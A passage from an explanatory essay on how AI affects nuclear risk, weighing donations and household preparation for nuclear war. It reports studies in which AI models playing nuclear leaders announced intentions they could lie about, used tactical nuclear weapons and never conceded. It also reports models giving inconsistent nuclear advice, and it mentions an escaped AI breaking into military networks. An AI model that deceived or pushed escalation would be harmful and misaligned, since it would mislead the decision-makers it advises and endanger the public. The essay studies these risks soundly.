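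Delay looks less favorable if Ruth counts only people alive now. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million lives. A 0.25 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people means five million expected deaths, so the ratio of lives saved to lives lost falls from 300 to 16.

The number of years also affects what nuclear work is worth. If powerful AI will either destroy humanity or remove the nuclear danger, only the years before it arrives count. At 0.25 percent a year, which is close to the median expert's forecast, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is:

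over 5 years: 1 − 0.9975^5 = 1.2%

over 20 years: 1 − 0.9975^20 = 4.9%

The shorter period leaves only a quarter as much nuclear risk to reduce. Slow projects lose an even larger share of their benefit. For example, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would give 17 years of protection in the longer period but only two in the shorter one.

These figures hold only if the yearly risk stays the same, but rivalry over AI could raise it. If the risk tripled to 0.75 percent, the chance of catastrophe over five years would be 3.7 percent, the same as over fifteen years at the ordinary rate.

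### Whether AI would remove the nuclear danger

McAleese assumes that a superintelligence with the right goals would be powerful enough to eliminate the remaining risks. But the main obstacle to nuclear disarmament is distrust between governments, not a lack of intelligence, since engineers already know how to dismantle a warhead. AI might help inspectors check a treaty. It might also help one country design a missile shield, which could be dangerous because rivals would have a reason to act before it was finished. An AI system could disarm unwilling governments only by overpowering them, which is close to what people who worry about AI already fear.

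Predictions of this kind have failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of these happened. Russell was right about how destructive the bomb was, but he greatly overestimated how much it would change politics.

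Suppose Ruth expects powerful AI in five years but thinks there is an even chance that the nuclear danger will continue for fifteen years after that. The risk that nuclear work could reduce is then about 3.1 percent, or 63 percent of the twenty-year figure. Her view of how AI would affect world politics therefore matters as much as her view of when it will arrive.

### AI in warning systems

The United States is modernising the systems that detect an attack and carry orders to its nuclear forces. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that states have begun adding AI to nuclear systems before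 putting the necessary safeguards in place.

AI may become part of nuclear command systems without the public learning how far this has gone. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), skilled forecasters estimated the chance that neural networks, the software behind modern AI, would become an essential part of these systems by 2028 and that this would be public by 2038. They gave 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. One forecaster thought there was a 70 percent chance that China would do this, but only a 15 percent chance that it would become public if so, which multiplies to about 11 percent. A forecaster can therefore give a low number on this question while strongly expecting the technology to be adopted.

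Better warning systems might not make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders may trust the remaining alarms more. Suppose one false alarm reaches a president every ten years, and the president has a 2 percent chance of launching in response. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.2 percent a year. If AI filters out four of every five false alarms, the risk falls to 0.04 percent. But if greater trust in the system raises the chance of launching to 10 percent per alarm, the risk returns to 0.2 percent.

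In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who call for a "human in the loop" probably imagine someone like him, but that human oversight does not remove the dangers of military AI. An officer whose system had been right for years would have less reason to doubt it than Petrov had.

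### What AI models recommend in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie. Occasionally the simulation imitated an accident by replacing a side's move with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew the move was accidental.

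| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

King's College London announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, but that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as mild as an alert. All-out war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through a simulated accident that happened after it had already chosen an extreme move. But all three models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in most of their games, and none ever made a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

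Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Since each game ended with a winner, a model that was behind near a deadline had little to gain from restraint. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. It favours detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, that draw on exercises with human players.

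*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, asked eight models for advice instead of making them compete. International relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far a state should escalate a crisis. The researchers varied the country being advised and put every question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

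Both studies included GPT-5.2, so its behaviour seems to depend heavily on the setting. Part of the gap comes from differences in how the studies count nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to nuclear use in 28 percent of games. That is still well below GPT-5.2's 64 percent. The presence of an opponent and the prospect of losing probably account for much of the rest.

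For anyone using these models as advisers, their inconsistency may be more worrying than their aggression. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. An officer who asked once would see one confident answer, with no sign that the next might differ. The models also chose nuclear options more often for North Korea (31 percent of the time) than for the United States (10 percent), although some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

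Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their results can't show whether AI models would give worse advice than human staff. An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues say it found that models could be more aggressive than the experts.

In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists. The wargames are therefore better evidence about the advice leaders may receive than about machines launching missiles by themselves. They are weak evidence of how much AI raises the yearly risk of war, because no study has measured how often leaders would follow that advice.

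### Hidden forces and rival AI projects

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make it much easier to locate missiles, warheads and submarines. A government that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would be under pressure to use them early in a crisis.

An attacker would need very good detection to make a first strike safe. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an enemy has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent. If the enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding each, that chance is still 65 percent. But these calculations assume that each search succeeds or fails independently, and a single breakthrough in tracking could expose the whole fleet. The defender also can't be sure how good the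 enemy's detection is, so fear of a breakthrough could do damage even if nobody had made one.

Some governments may see an advantage in giving up human control. According to Payne's summary, an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because people have less power to call them off. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) makes the same case to a wider audience. If they are right, a weaker state could be tempted to automate its retaliation, and it would then have no one in Petrov's position to stop a false alarm from triggering a launch.

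A government that thought a rival was about to build an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the attack could escalate to nuclear war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a possible "AI cold war" that would make armed conflict more likely, discourage safety precautions and hinder cooperation. No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project for this reason, so the danger can't be estimated from past cases. It would grow if governments came to believe that whoever finished first would dominate everyone else.

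### What governments have promised

Bunn wrote that all the nuclear-armed states had committed to human control of launch decisions, but Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine, leaving out Israel and North Korea. According to Keating, the United States and China jointly declared in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

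The newest promise is broader but less specific. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described the agreement as covering only major military operations. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

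A promise to keep humans in control does not cover the information that AI gives them. It would also be hard to check, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell what software a rival's command centre runs. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead over China, so the agreement was never meant to slow the race to build more capable AI. It addresses one route from AI to nuclear war and does little about loss of control over AI.

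### What a nuclear war would do to AI

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and large data centres need a large, steady supply of electricity. A war that destroyed the factories or the power supply could set AI development back by years. It could also make powerful AI more dangerous when it eventually arrives. McAleese expects a war between great powers to undermine cooperation and increase technological competition, and the permanent dictatorship that Shulman fears is one possible result. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the term "risk factor" for an event like this, which makes other existential catastrophes more likely even if it doesn't destroy humanity's future itself.

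Using McAleese's guess to argue for war would be grotesque, and for people alive now the argument fails even if we only count lives. If each year of delay lowers AI risk by one percentage point, a war that delayed AI by ten years would lower it by ten. Cutting the chance that everyone dies by ten points would save 800 million lives in expectation, but the war might kill two billion.

For the far future, the gain and loss from a war are closer in size. The researchers surveyed by Denkenberger and colleagues thought a full-scale war would destroy 42 percent of humanity's long-term potential, but Sandberg's figure was 7 percent, which is less than the supposed gain of ten points. That gain is overstated, however. McAleese's guess was about a year of safety research, and a war would kill many of the researchers, close their laboratories and leave governments with more urgent problems. If research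 continued at half its former pace, the gain would be five points, less than even Sandberg's estimate of the loss. A hurried race to rebuild could eliminate the remaining gain.

Governments could also delay AI by agreement, without killing the researchers or interrupting their work. Most people think it would be wrong to welcome the deaths of billions, whatever the calculated benefit. The possibility that war would delay AI makes the long-term value of preventing war less certain, but a more reckless AI race afterwards could raise that value as easily as the delay could lower it.

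### Whether short timelines make nuclear work pointless

Work on nuclear risk could still be useful even if powerful AI is only a few years away. Some people argue that work on anything but AI would then be useless, and the hopeful version of their argument is that well-behaved AI will solve the other problems. That may be true of problems that mainly need an invention, such as malaria, where no one benefits from keeping drugs ineffective. But nuclear rivals would each use AI to pursue their own advantage. Even if AI does end the danger in five years, people could die in a nuclear war before then. Someone confident that AI will solve every problem could also use this argument to dismiss work on AI safety.

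The risk that AI kills everyone makes nuclear work less valuable, but how much less depends on the probability. If Ruth gives extinction from AI a 10 percent chance, then in the other 90 percent of cases the people saved by nuclear work go on living. She would need to be nearly certain of extinction to accept the pessimistic argument that nothing else matters because AI will probably kill everyone. Nuclear war could also make most other work pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should drop everything else to prevent it.

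The third version is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that it is better to save money and wait. This is poor advice for nuclear risk, which is a state risk and so builds up during the wait. Waiting could also leave the field without experienced people, who won't necessarily be available when a donor is ready to pay them again. If Ruth has no idea whether AI will make a project more or less useful, the two possibilities may cancel out, leaving her original estimate as her best one.

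A milder claim survives these objections. If powerful AI arrives in five years instead of twenty and ends the nuclear danger, nuclear work keeps about 25 percent of its value. A 10 percent chance that AI then kills everyone lowers this to 23 percent:

(1.2% ÷ 4.9%) × 90% = about 23%

A cut of that size can change a close ranking. The earlier example of a war that wrecks NATO and Russia counted ten years of nuclear risk. With the funding figures used there, an extra dollar spent on nuclear risk did slightly more good for the far future than an extra dollar spent on AI risk. Counting only five years halves the value of the nuclear dollar, so the AI dollar does almost twice as much good as the nuclear one.

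People who favour AI work often have a simpler reason. They think AI matters so much that it comes first even if other causes keep their full value. Short timelines can support this view by making the danger more urgent, but Ruth still has to compare particular projects. A few nuclear projects become more valuable because AI is advancing quickly. For example, rules for AI in early-warning systems would have achieved little in 1995 but could matter a great deal in the next five years.

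### Work that reduces both risks

Accidents occurred in 86 percent of Payne's simulated games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate attacks. With a reliable line of communication, a leader could explain to a rival that a missile test had gone wrong, or that an escaped AI system had broken into a military network without orders. The July 2026 break-in makes the second case easier to imagine.

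The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is developing such a system, called CATALINK. It resembles the crisis network that experts in the 2024 survey thought would cut nuclear risk by a quarter. The institute also trains mid-career national security staff in how AI works. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes the first group's week in the San Francisco Bay Area and argues that nuclear policymakers and AI developers urgently need to understand each other's fields. Donors like Ruth can support this kind of work directly.

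Keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions takes more than a pledge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new fail-safe review that looks for ways AI could contribute to a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Part of such a review could use Jensen and colleagues' methods. Testers would ask an advisory model the same question many times, changing the order of the options and the country it advises, to see whether its recommendation stays the same. A military could make passing such tests a condition of buying the software. Each state can do all this without waiting for a treaty.

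Agreements between great powers could do more, but they are much harder to reach. McAleese lists keeping the peace among the few actions that look good in almost any future, because it lowers nuclear risk and leaves room for governments to cooperate on AI. Limits on AI development would also require ways for rivals to check each other's compliance, a problem arms control negotiators have worked on for decades. Ruth's $3,000 would make little difference to a summit, but it could help pay for the small groups that prepare proposals beforehand.

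A project that helps with both problems can still do less good than one that specialises. Suppose a joint project does 60 percent as much for each cause as the best specialised project does for its own. If the two specialised projects are equally valuable, the joint one is worth 120 percent of either. But if the best AI project is worth 5 units and the best nuclear project 1, the joint project is worth only 3.6. To match the AI project, it would have to do at least 83 percent as much for each cause as the specialised projects do. Reviews of nuclear command systems might do that much for nuclear risk, but they are unlikely to for AI risk, because they do little to stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control.

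## Preparing a household for nuclear war

Ruth's donations and working hours might lower the risk for everyone, but they would barely change her own family's chance of surviving. Preparing at home could raise that chance much more, provided the family is far enough from an explosion to live through the first minute.

### Which deaths preparation can prevent

Stored supplies can't protect someone close to a nuclear explosion. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issues the main official guidance in the United States. Its *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022) advises medical teams to wait until after the first few days to work in the area of severe damage, because so few people there would survive. Farther out, many people would have injuries they could survive with basic treatment, but they might not get it because the country's burn centres have only about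 1,800 beds.

Fallout is different because it takes time to arrive and loses strength quickly, and ordinary buildings block much of its radiation. The Center for Health Security's *Rad Resilient City Initiative* cites federal modelling of a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level in Los Angeles, which found that 280,000 lives would be saved if everyone in the path of dangerous fallout quickly went into a basement or somewhere equally protective. Dillon's *Shelter-Evacuation Products*, a report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, says more cautiously that the right response in the first hours to days may save more than 100,000 lives. The Los Angeles figure assumes that only one small bomb explodes. After a war, survivors would get much less help from outside.

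If one 800-kiloton weapon hit the air force base 25 kilometres from Ruth's home, her family would be well beyond the range of third-degree burns. Their main danger would be fallout, if the weapon exploded near the ground and the wind blew towards them. An explosion high in the air produces much less local fallout but causes blast damage and burns over a larger area. If an enemy also targeted her city, the distance from her house to the city centre would probably matter more than anything she had stored.

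The slowest deaths would come from the loss of clean water, medicine and food. These losses are the easiest to prepare for, and they could threaten even people who were not exposed to fallout.

### The first hours and days

FEMA's basic advice to the public is to get inside, stay inside and stay tuned. Officials might have only 15 to 30 minutes to warn people of a missile attack, so the best shelter is usually the nearest solid building. A parent who drives across town to collect a child from school could still be in the car when fallout arrives, and cars give very little protection.

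Shelters differ in their protection factor, the number by which they divide the radiation dose a person would receive outdoors. FEMA considers 10 adequate. Basements, tunnels, underground car parks and the middle of large concrete or brick buildings usually reach it, but a timber house without a basement usually does not. Suppose the fallout outside would give an unprotected person a dose of 10 gray, the standard unit of absorbed radiation. FEMA's table of health effects then implies roughly the following, for someone who gets no treatment:

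| Shelter | Protection factor | Dose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 gray | Death within weeks |
| Poor | 2 | 5 gray | About an even chance of death |
| Better | 4 | 2.5 gray | Probable survival |
| Adequate | 10 | 1 gray | Very likely survival |

Someone in a poor shelter may do better to move, because several hours there can give a larger dose than a short walk through fresh fallout. If an adequate shelter is within 15 minutes' travel, FEMA advises leaving a shelter with a protection factor of 2 no later than 30 minutes after the explosion, and one with a factor of 4 after an hour or two. The best time to move doesn't depend on how intense the fallout is, because stronger fallout raises the dose from walking and the dose from staying in the same proportion.

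People who reach good shelter should stay there for at least 12 to 24 hours. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fallout becomes ten times weaker each time the fallout's age increases sevenfold, so after a day it is about 2 percent as strong as it was after an hour. FEMA strongly discourages people from driving away on their own initiative, since they could block the roads or head into worse fallout. Those who do leave should travel at right angles to the fallout's path. If fire threatens the shelter, people should leave even if the radiation is still strong, because fire is the more immediate danger.

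It is less useful to seal the shelter with plastic sheeting and tape for the first few hours, as a preparedness guide that circulated online in 2022 recommends. FEMA says a shelter does not have to be airtight, and that people should close doors and windows but keep enough ventilation to breathe safely. Most fallout particles are too large for inhaling them to be the main worry. Anyone who has been outside can remove most of the contamination by taking off their outer clothes and wiping exposed skin.

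Ruth's most valuable preparation may therefore be free. She can find out whether her house has a protection factor near 10, choose a better building nearby if it does not, and agree with her husband that each of them will shelter wherever they are.

### Water, medicine and food

Taps depend on electric pumps, so they could fail in a power cut, and surface water could contain fallout. The usual American advice is to store a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day, so the family of three would need 42 gallons for two weeks. With a battery or hand-cranked radio, they could hear when it was safe to go out. If anyone in the family depends on a daily medicine, a spare month's supply could matter more than the rest of the kit.

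Potassium iodide tablets are a common purchase, but they protect only the thyroid gland. They fill it with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine, and they do nothing against radiation from fallout outside the body. Many cheap radiation meters are a poor buy because they can't measure above about 100 microsieverts an hour, and dangerous fallout can be hundreds of times stronger.

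A single nuclear weapon detonated high above the United States could damage electrical equipment across much of the country. Large transformers take a year or two to replace, so the power might be out for months. The 2022 guide suggests wrapping small electronics in a layer of plastic and five layers of kitchen foil. The effects on such devices are poorly studied, according to the guide, but the precaution costs almost nothing.

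Food for a few months is cheaper than most people expect, though some online estimates of how much to store are too low. One writer recommended 300 pounds (136 kilograms) of rice and beans as a year's supply for one person. At 3,700 kilocalories per kilogram, that provides 1,380 kilocalories a day, well below the 1,910 an average person needs. Eating at that level for three months takes about 47 kilograms per person. For Ruth's family, that would cost roughly $300 to $600 at 2022 prices of $1 to $2 a pound.

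Such a store could feed the family during the weeks after lorries stop running and before anyone organises rationing. It would not outlast a nuclear winter, and feeding people through years of poor harvests would depend on governments and the resilient foods described earlier. The family would also have to decide whether to share its food with hungry neighbours, however much it had stored.

### Estimating one person's risk

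How much Ruth should spend on these preparations depends on how likely her family is to need them. A person can estimate their own risk of being killed by multiplying a chain of probabilities that nuclear-armed states go to war with each other, that the war escalates, that a weapon hits their city, that they haven't left, and that the explosion kills them.

The best-documented attempt came in March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Samotsvety (2022), the forecasting group, collected estimates from eight skilled forecasters of a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion within the next month. They combined the answers after leaving out the highest and lowest:

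0.067% (nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia) × 18% (London hit) × 25% (failure to leave in time) × 78% (death) = about 24 in a million

A one-in-a-million chance of death is called a micromort, so Samotsvety's estimate for London was 24 micromorts. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. Samotsvety thought most people would lose more than that by leaving London, and advised them to stay. They put the risk in San Francisco and most other major cities at half to two-thirds of London's.

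Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist who had worked on the Senate's approval of New START, gave an estimate about 15 times as high. He added an earlier step, a 5 percent chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year, and put the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25 percent. A blogger then compared the two forecasts and produced a third that fell between them.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | The blogger |
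|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used between NATO and Russia | 0.067% a month | 0.10% a month | 0.85% a year |
| The city is hit | 18% | 65% | 23% |
| The person has not left | 25% | 70% | 50% |
| The person dies | 78% | 78% | 50% |
| Risk of death | 24 micromorts a month | 370 micromorts a month | 500 micromorts a year, about 100 of them in the first month |

The widest disagreement was over whether leaders could stop a nuclear war from spreading once it had begun. Scoblic pointed out that strategists have argued about this since the start of the Cold War and that Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres. He thought the estimate of an 18 percent chance that London would be hit was far too low. The blogger was more hopeful because NATO now has much stronger conventional forces than Russia and would have little reason to use nuclear weapons itself.

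In reply, two of the Samotsvety forecasters argued that ignorance does not imply 50-50 odds. They said a first use might be a single accident, stay within Ukraine, stay within Europe or spread to cities like London, and someone with no idea which would happen should give each outcome 25 percent. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Splitting "stays within Ukraine" into several smaller outcomes would make the spread to London look less likely without any new evidence. He seems right, but the objection also applies to his own 65 percent, since he chose it largely by judgment.

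The next largest gap, over escape, came partly from a misunderstanding. Scoblic had pictured Londoners trying to leave after nuclear weapons had exploded in Europe, when everyone else was on the roads too. Samotsvety was thinking of readers who would leave at an earlier warning sign. Scoblic agreed that these people would have a better chance, but doubted that many would follow their plans or stay away for months.

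Samotsvety's individual forecasts differed far more than these averages, ranging from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. For someone with 50 years to live, that is an expected loss of between a sixth of a second and two days. The Carnegie Endowment gives a slightly wider range for the same forecasts, from 0.00005 to 200 micromorts, and describes it as a spread of seven orders of magnitude. All eight forecasters had good records. Leaving out the extreme forecasts gives a neater answer but doesn't show that they were wrong.

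Scoblic also disliked measuring nuclear danger in micromorts or lost hours, which he thought made it seem trivial and might lead governments to neglect it. His warning is fair for politics, because a personal risk of death leaves out almost everything a nuclear war would destroy. But Ruth is choosing what to buy for her own household, and to do that she needs some way to compare this danger with others.

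### What preparation is worth

The London forecasts covered one city during one crisis. For a decision about supplies that will last for years, Ruth can start from the yearly rates worked out earlier, about 0.26 percent from nuclear experts and 0.05 percent from superforecasters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 percent of such catastrophes reach the United States, and that preparation then raises each family member's chance of survival by ten percentage points. Using unrounded rates, the gain for each person is:

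Experts: 0.256% × 40% × 10% = 102 micromorts a year

Superforecasters: 0.050% × 40% × 10% = 20 micromorts a year

The ten points are the least certain input. If 30 percent of the population would die whether or not they prepared, 40 percent would live either way, and preparing might save the remaining 30 percent, it would have to save a third of that last group to add ten points. It could easily save far fewer, for example if many families were away from home when the war began.

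Economists put a price on the gain using the value of a statistical life, which they work out from what people pay to avoid small risks. *RFC WWIII*, an online essay written in the first days of the war in Ukraine, uses $10 million, or $10 per micromort. US government departments have recently used about $13 million, which would raise the results below by about 30 percent.

At $10 per micromort, preparation is worth $1,020 a year per person at the experts' rate and $200 at the superforecasters', or $3,060 and $600 for a family of three. If a kit of water containers, a radio, lights and first-aid supplies costs $400, three months of food costs $600, and Ruth replaces everything after five years, she would spend $200 a year, which is less than the benefit at either rate. The purchase would break even if it raised each person's chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points at the experts'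 rate, or 3.3 at the superforecasters'. Eating and replacing the food as they went along would cost the family even less.

Food that only postpones death is worth much less. If it gave someone two extra weeks, and a year of life is worth $100,000, those weeks would be worth about $4,000. At the experts' rate, the person would need the food in only about one year in a thousand, so having it stored is worth about $4 a year. Stored food is therefore valuable mainly if it lasts until help or a harvest arrives.

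The costs and benefits of moving house are much closer. Suppose a home farther from both the city and the base added another 20 points. On the same assumptions, the family would gain $6,120 a year on the experts' rate and $1,200 on the superforecasters'. Selling one house and buying another might cost $30,000, or $3,000 a year over ten years. If Ruth also had to drive an extra 64 kilometres on each of 230 working days, she would drive nearly 15,000 more kilometres a year. At the commonly quoted figure of one micromort per 370 kilometres by car, that would add about 40 micromorts a year to her own risk. On the superforecasters' rate, this would cancel the whole benefit of the move for her, though not for her husband and daughter. An extra hour a day in the car, at $25 an hour, would cost another $5,750 a year. The costs of moving would then exceed the benefits on both rates, but if the family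 were going to move anyway, choosing a safer area might cost them very little.

*RFC WWIII* gives its author's personal value of a life as $10 billion, a thousand times the figure used here. At that value and the experts' rate, the kit and food would be worth more than $1 million a year to each member of Ruth's family. But the risk of death on a 370-kilometre drive would also count as a $10,000 loss, and hardly any drivers behave as if it did. Someone who applies such a high value only to nuclear war will spend too much on it compared with other dangers.

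### When to leave a city

Leaving temporarily could give some of the protection of a move without the permanent costs, if Ruth knew when to go. This question became urgent in October 2022, as Russia's army lost ground in Ukraine and its leaders hinted at nuclear use. Samotsvety (2022) updated its London forecast with a new chain:

5.3% (Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month) × 2.5% (nuclear conflict spreads within another month) × 14% (London is hit within a month after that) = about 0.02%

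The seven forecasters again differed widely. On the last step, one gave London a 99.85 percent chance of being hit and another gave it 0.2 percent. Their combined direct estimate of the chance of a strike on London in October was 0.066 percent. This was more than three times the chain's result, though it should have been lower because the chain allowed up to three months. Samotsvety regarded a threefold difference as fairly normal for such unlikely events.

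They estimated that someone who stayed in London for the next one to three months would lose an expected 2 to 300 hours of life. They still thought most readers would lose more by leaving, but they recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon.

The journalist Kelsey Piper feared that many people would overreact if that happened. She expected them to flee to remote places with poor internet connections, follow the news obsessively and abandon useful work for weeks. She thought people in her circle had similarly given up more during COVID-19 than the danger justified. She knew nobody in that circle who had died of the disease, but she knew of a healthy young person who died after avoiding medical care for fear of catching it. She also argued that people who left could get most of the protection by going to a smaller city nearby, and that people could stay put after the first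 nuclear use and leave at the next alarming event.

Piper's critics replied that waiting could mean leaving at the same time as everyone else. They argued that a person stuck in traffic is worse off than one in a basement, and that by then the war might be moving too fast to escape. One critic calculated that each hour spent in San Francisco after a tactical strike would mean losing about two hours of life. Piper answered that she did not expect a full nuclear war to follow immediately, and that disruption and childcare would make her only half as productive away from home.

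By Samotsvety's figures, whether to leave a city at once depends heavily on the chance of getting out later. After a first nuclear use in Ukraine, someone who stayed in London for the next two months would have a 2.5% × 14% × 78%, or about 0.28 percent, chance of dying there. With 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of 51 days, so leaving for the two months would be worthwhile even if life away were only a fifth as good as at home. But if someone who stayed at first had a 75 percent chance of escaping before a strike, the expected loss would fall to 13 days. Leaving at once would then be worthwhile only if it took away less than about a fifth of the value of those two months, and Piper says she would lose half her working time. The risk is also lower in San Francisco, which strengthens her case for staying.

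In the comments on her essay, Piper accepted that a tactical strike was a reasonable signal for some people to leave, depending on their work and where they could go. She mainly asked them to compare the drawbacks first, instead of considering only safety. Her position is close to Samotsvety's advice, although they still disagreed about how long it would be safe to wait.

There may be no clear signal to leave. Someone who leaves whenever tension rises will do so repeatedly, and will find it just as hard to know when to return. A false alarm could also start a war on an otherwise ordinary day. Samotsvety's forecasters put the chance of a strike on London in October without any earlier use in Ukraine at 0.006 percent, almost a third of the figure for the whole chain. Even a perfect plan for leaving after the first nuclear use would not have protected against that part of the risk. Someone who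 tries to fly abroad at the last moment may also have to wait for a scarce seat at an airport in a large city.

*RFC WWIII* recommends deciding in advance what level of risk would justify leaving. Otherwise a person can get used to each small increase in risk and never act. Ruth could write down two or three events that would make her leave, such as fighting between American and Russian troops, together with a place to stay and a date for reconsidering. This takes one evening, and even an imperfect plan is better than deciding in a panic.

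One critic objected to the whole discussion because people were posting about when they would leave, but hardly anyone was asking how to prevent a war or protect those who could not get away. Another commenter agreed but said that nuclear policy seems unusually closed to public influence. The critic answered that people could also work on helping others survive a war, and that anyone who finds a way to protect themselves can probably use it to protect a thousand others. Ruth could ask her water company whether it has an emergency supply plan, which might do more good than storing another case of bottled water at home.

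### Whether everyday risks matter more

An older argument against preparing is that the money is better spent guarding against ordinary dangers. An online essay from several years before the war in Ukraine told readers to buy a bike helmet instead of a fallout shelter. It argued that a fatal cycling accident leaves a person just as dead as a nuclear war does, and is much easier to prevent. It advised people who worry about nuclear war to try to make one less likely, since even a tiny reduction in risk would save more lives than preventing hundreds of accidents.

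The argument works well against expensive shelters. Suppose a shelter cost $50,000, lasted 25 years and raised the chance of survival by the same ten percentage points as the kit and food. It would cost Ruth's family $2,000 a year, more than three times its value at the superforecasters' rate. At the experts' rate it would be worth the cost, but not if the cheaper supplies already provided most of the protection.

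The argument is weaker against a modest kit. If Ruth drives 15,000 kilometres a year, her risk of dying in a car is about 41 micromorts. The supposed gain from preparing is two and a half times that at the experts' rate and half of it at the superforecasters' rate. Either would be a large effect for $200 a year, though the gain shrinks to 10 or 2 micromorts respectively if preparation adds only one point. Ruth can also afford a bike helmet as well as a radio. If she smoked or had untreated high blood pressure, dealing with that should come first, because the benefit would be larger and far more certain.

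Some people refuse to prepare because they would not want to survive. Life after a large nuclear war could be short and painful, with little medicine or dentistry, and the 2022 guide's advice on foil and iodine tablets would not change that. But the yearly rates used here cover any nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people. Many such catastrophes would leave most of the United States intact, and a family that had sheltered from fallout for two days might go back to something like its old life.

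Ruth can allow for the worst cases by giving the years after a war less value. If she thought them worth only a tenth of ordinary life, the benefit to her family would fall to about $306 a year at the experts' rate and $60 at the superforecasters'. Three months of food and a full kit, at $200 a year, would then be worth the money only at the experts' rate. Water and a radio, at $50 a year, would be worth it at either rate if they provided most of the protection. She might also value those years more highly for her daughter, who would have more of them in which conditions could improve.

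## Preparing a household for AI disasters

Stored water and a good basement could help in a nuclear war because many people would survive the explosions. Some AI disasters would leave no survivors, and others might barely affect a household, so Ruth first needs to work out which disasters her preparations could help with.

### When preparation helps

In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Norman (2026) argues that a family's preparations help only in a "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but people can still protect themselves. If AI kills everyone, even the most luxurious bunker won't save the family, and if life goes on much as before, the family won't need its preparations. Norman's examples of the messy middle include an AI-enabled pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on essential services, and a rogue AI that does great damage online before people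 contain it.

This test helps Ruth choose what to buy, but how much she should spend depends on how likely such disasters are and how much the supplies would help, and Norman estimates neither. He suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds, then going back to helping prevent the disasters.

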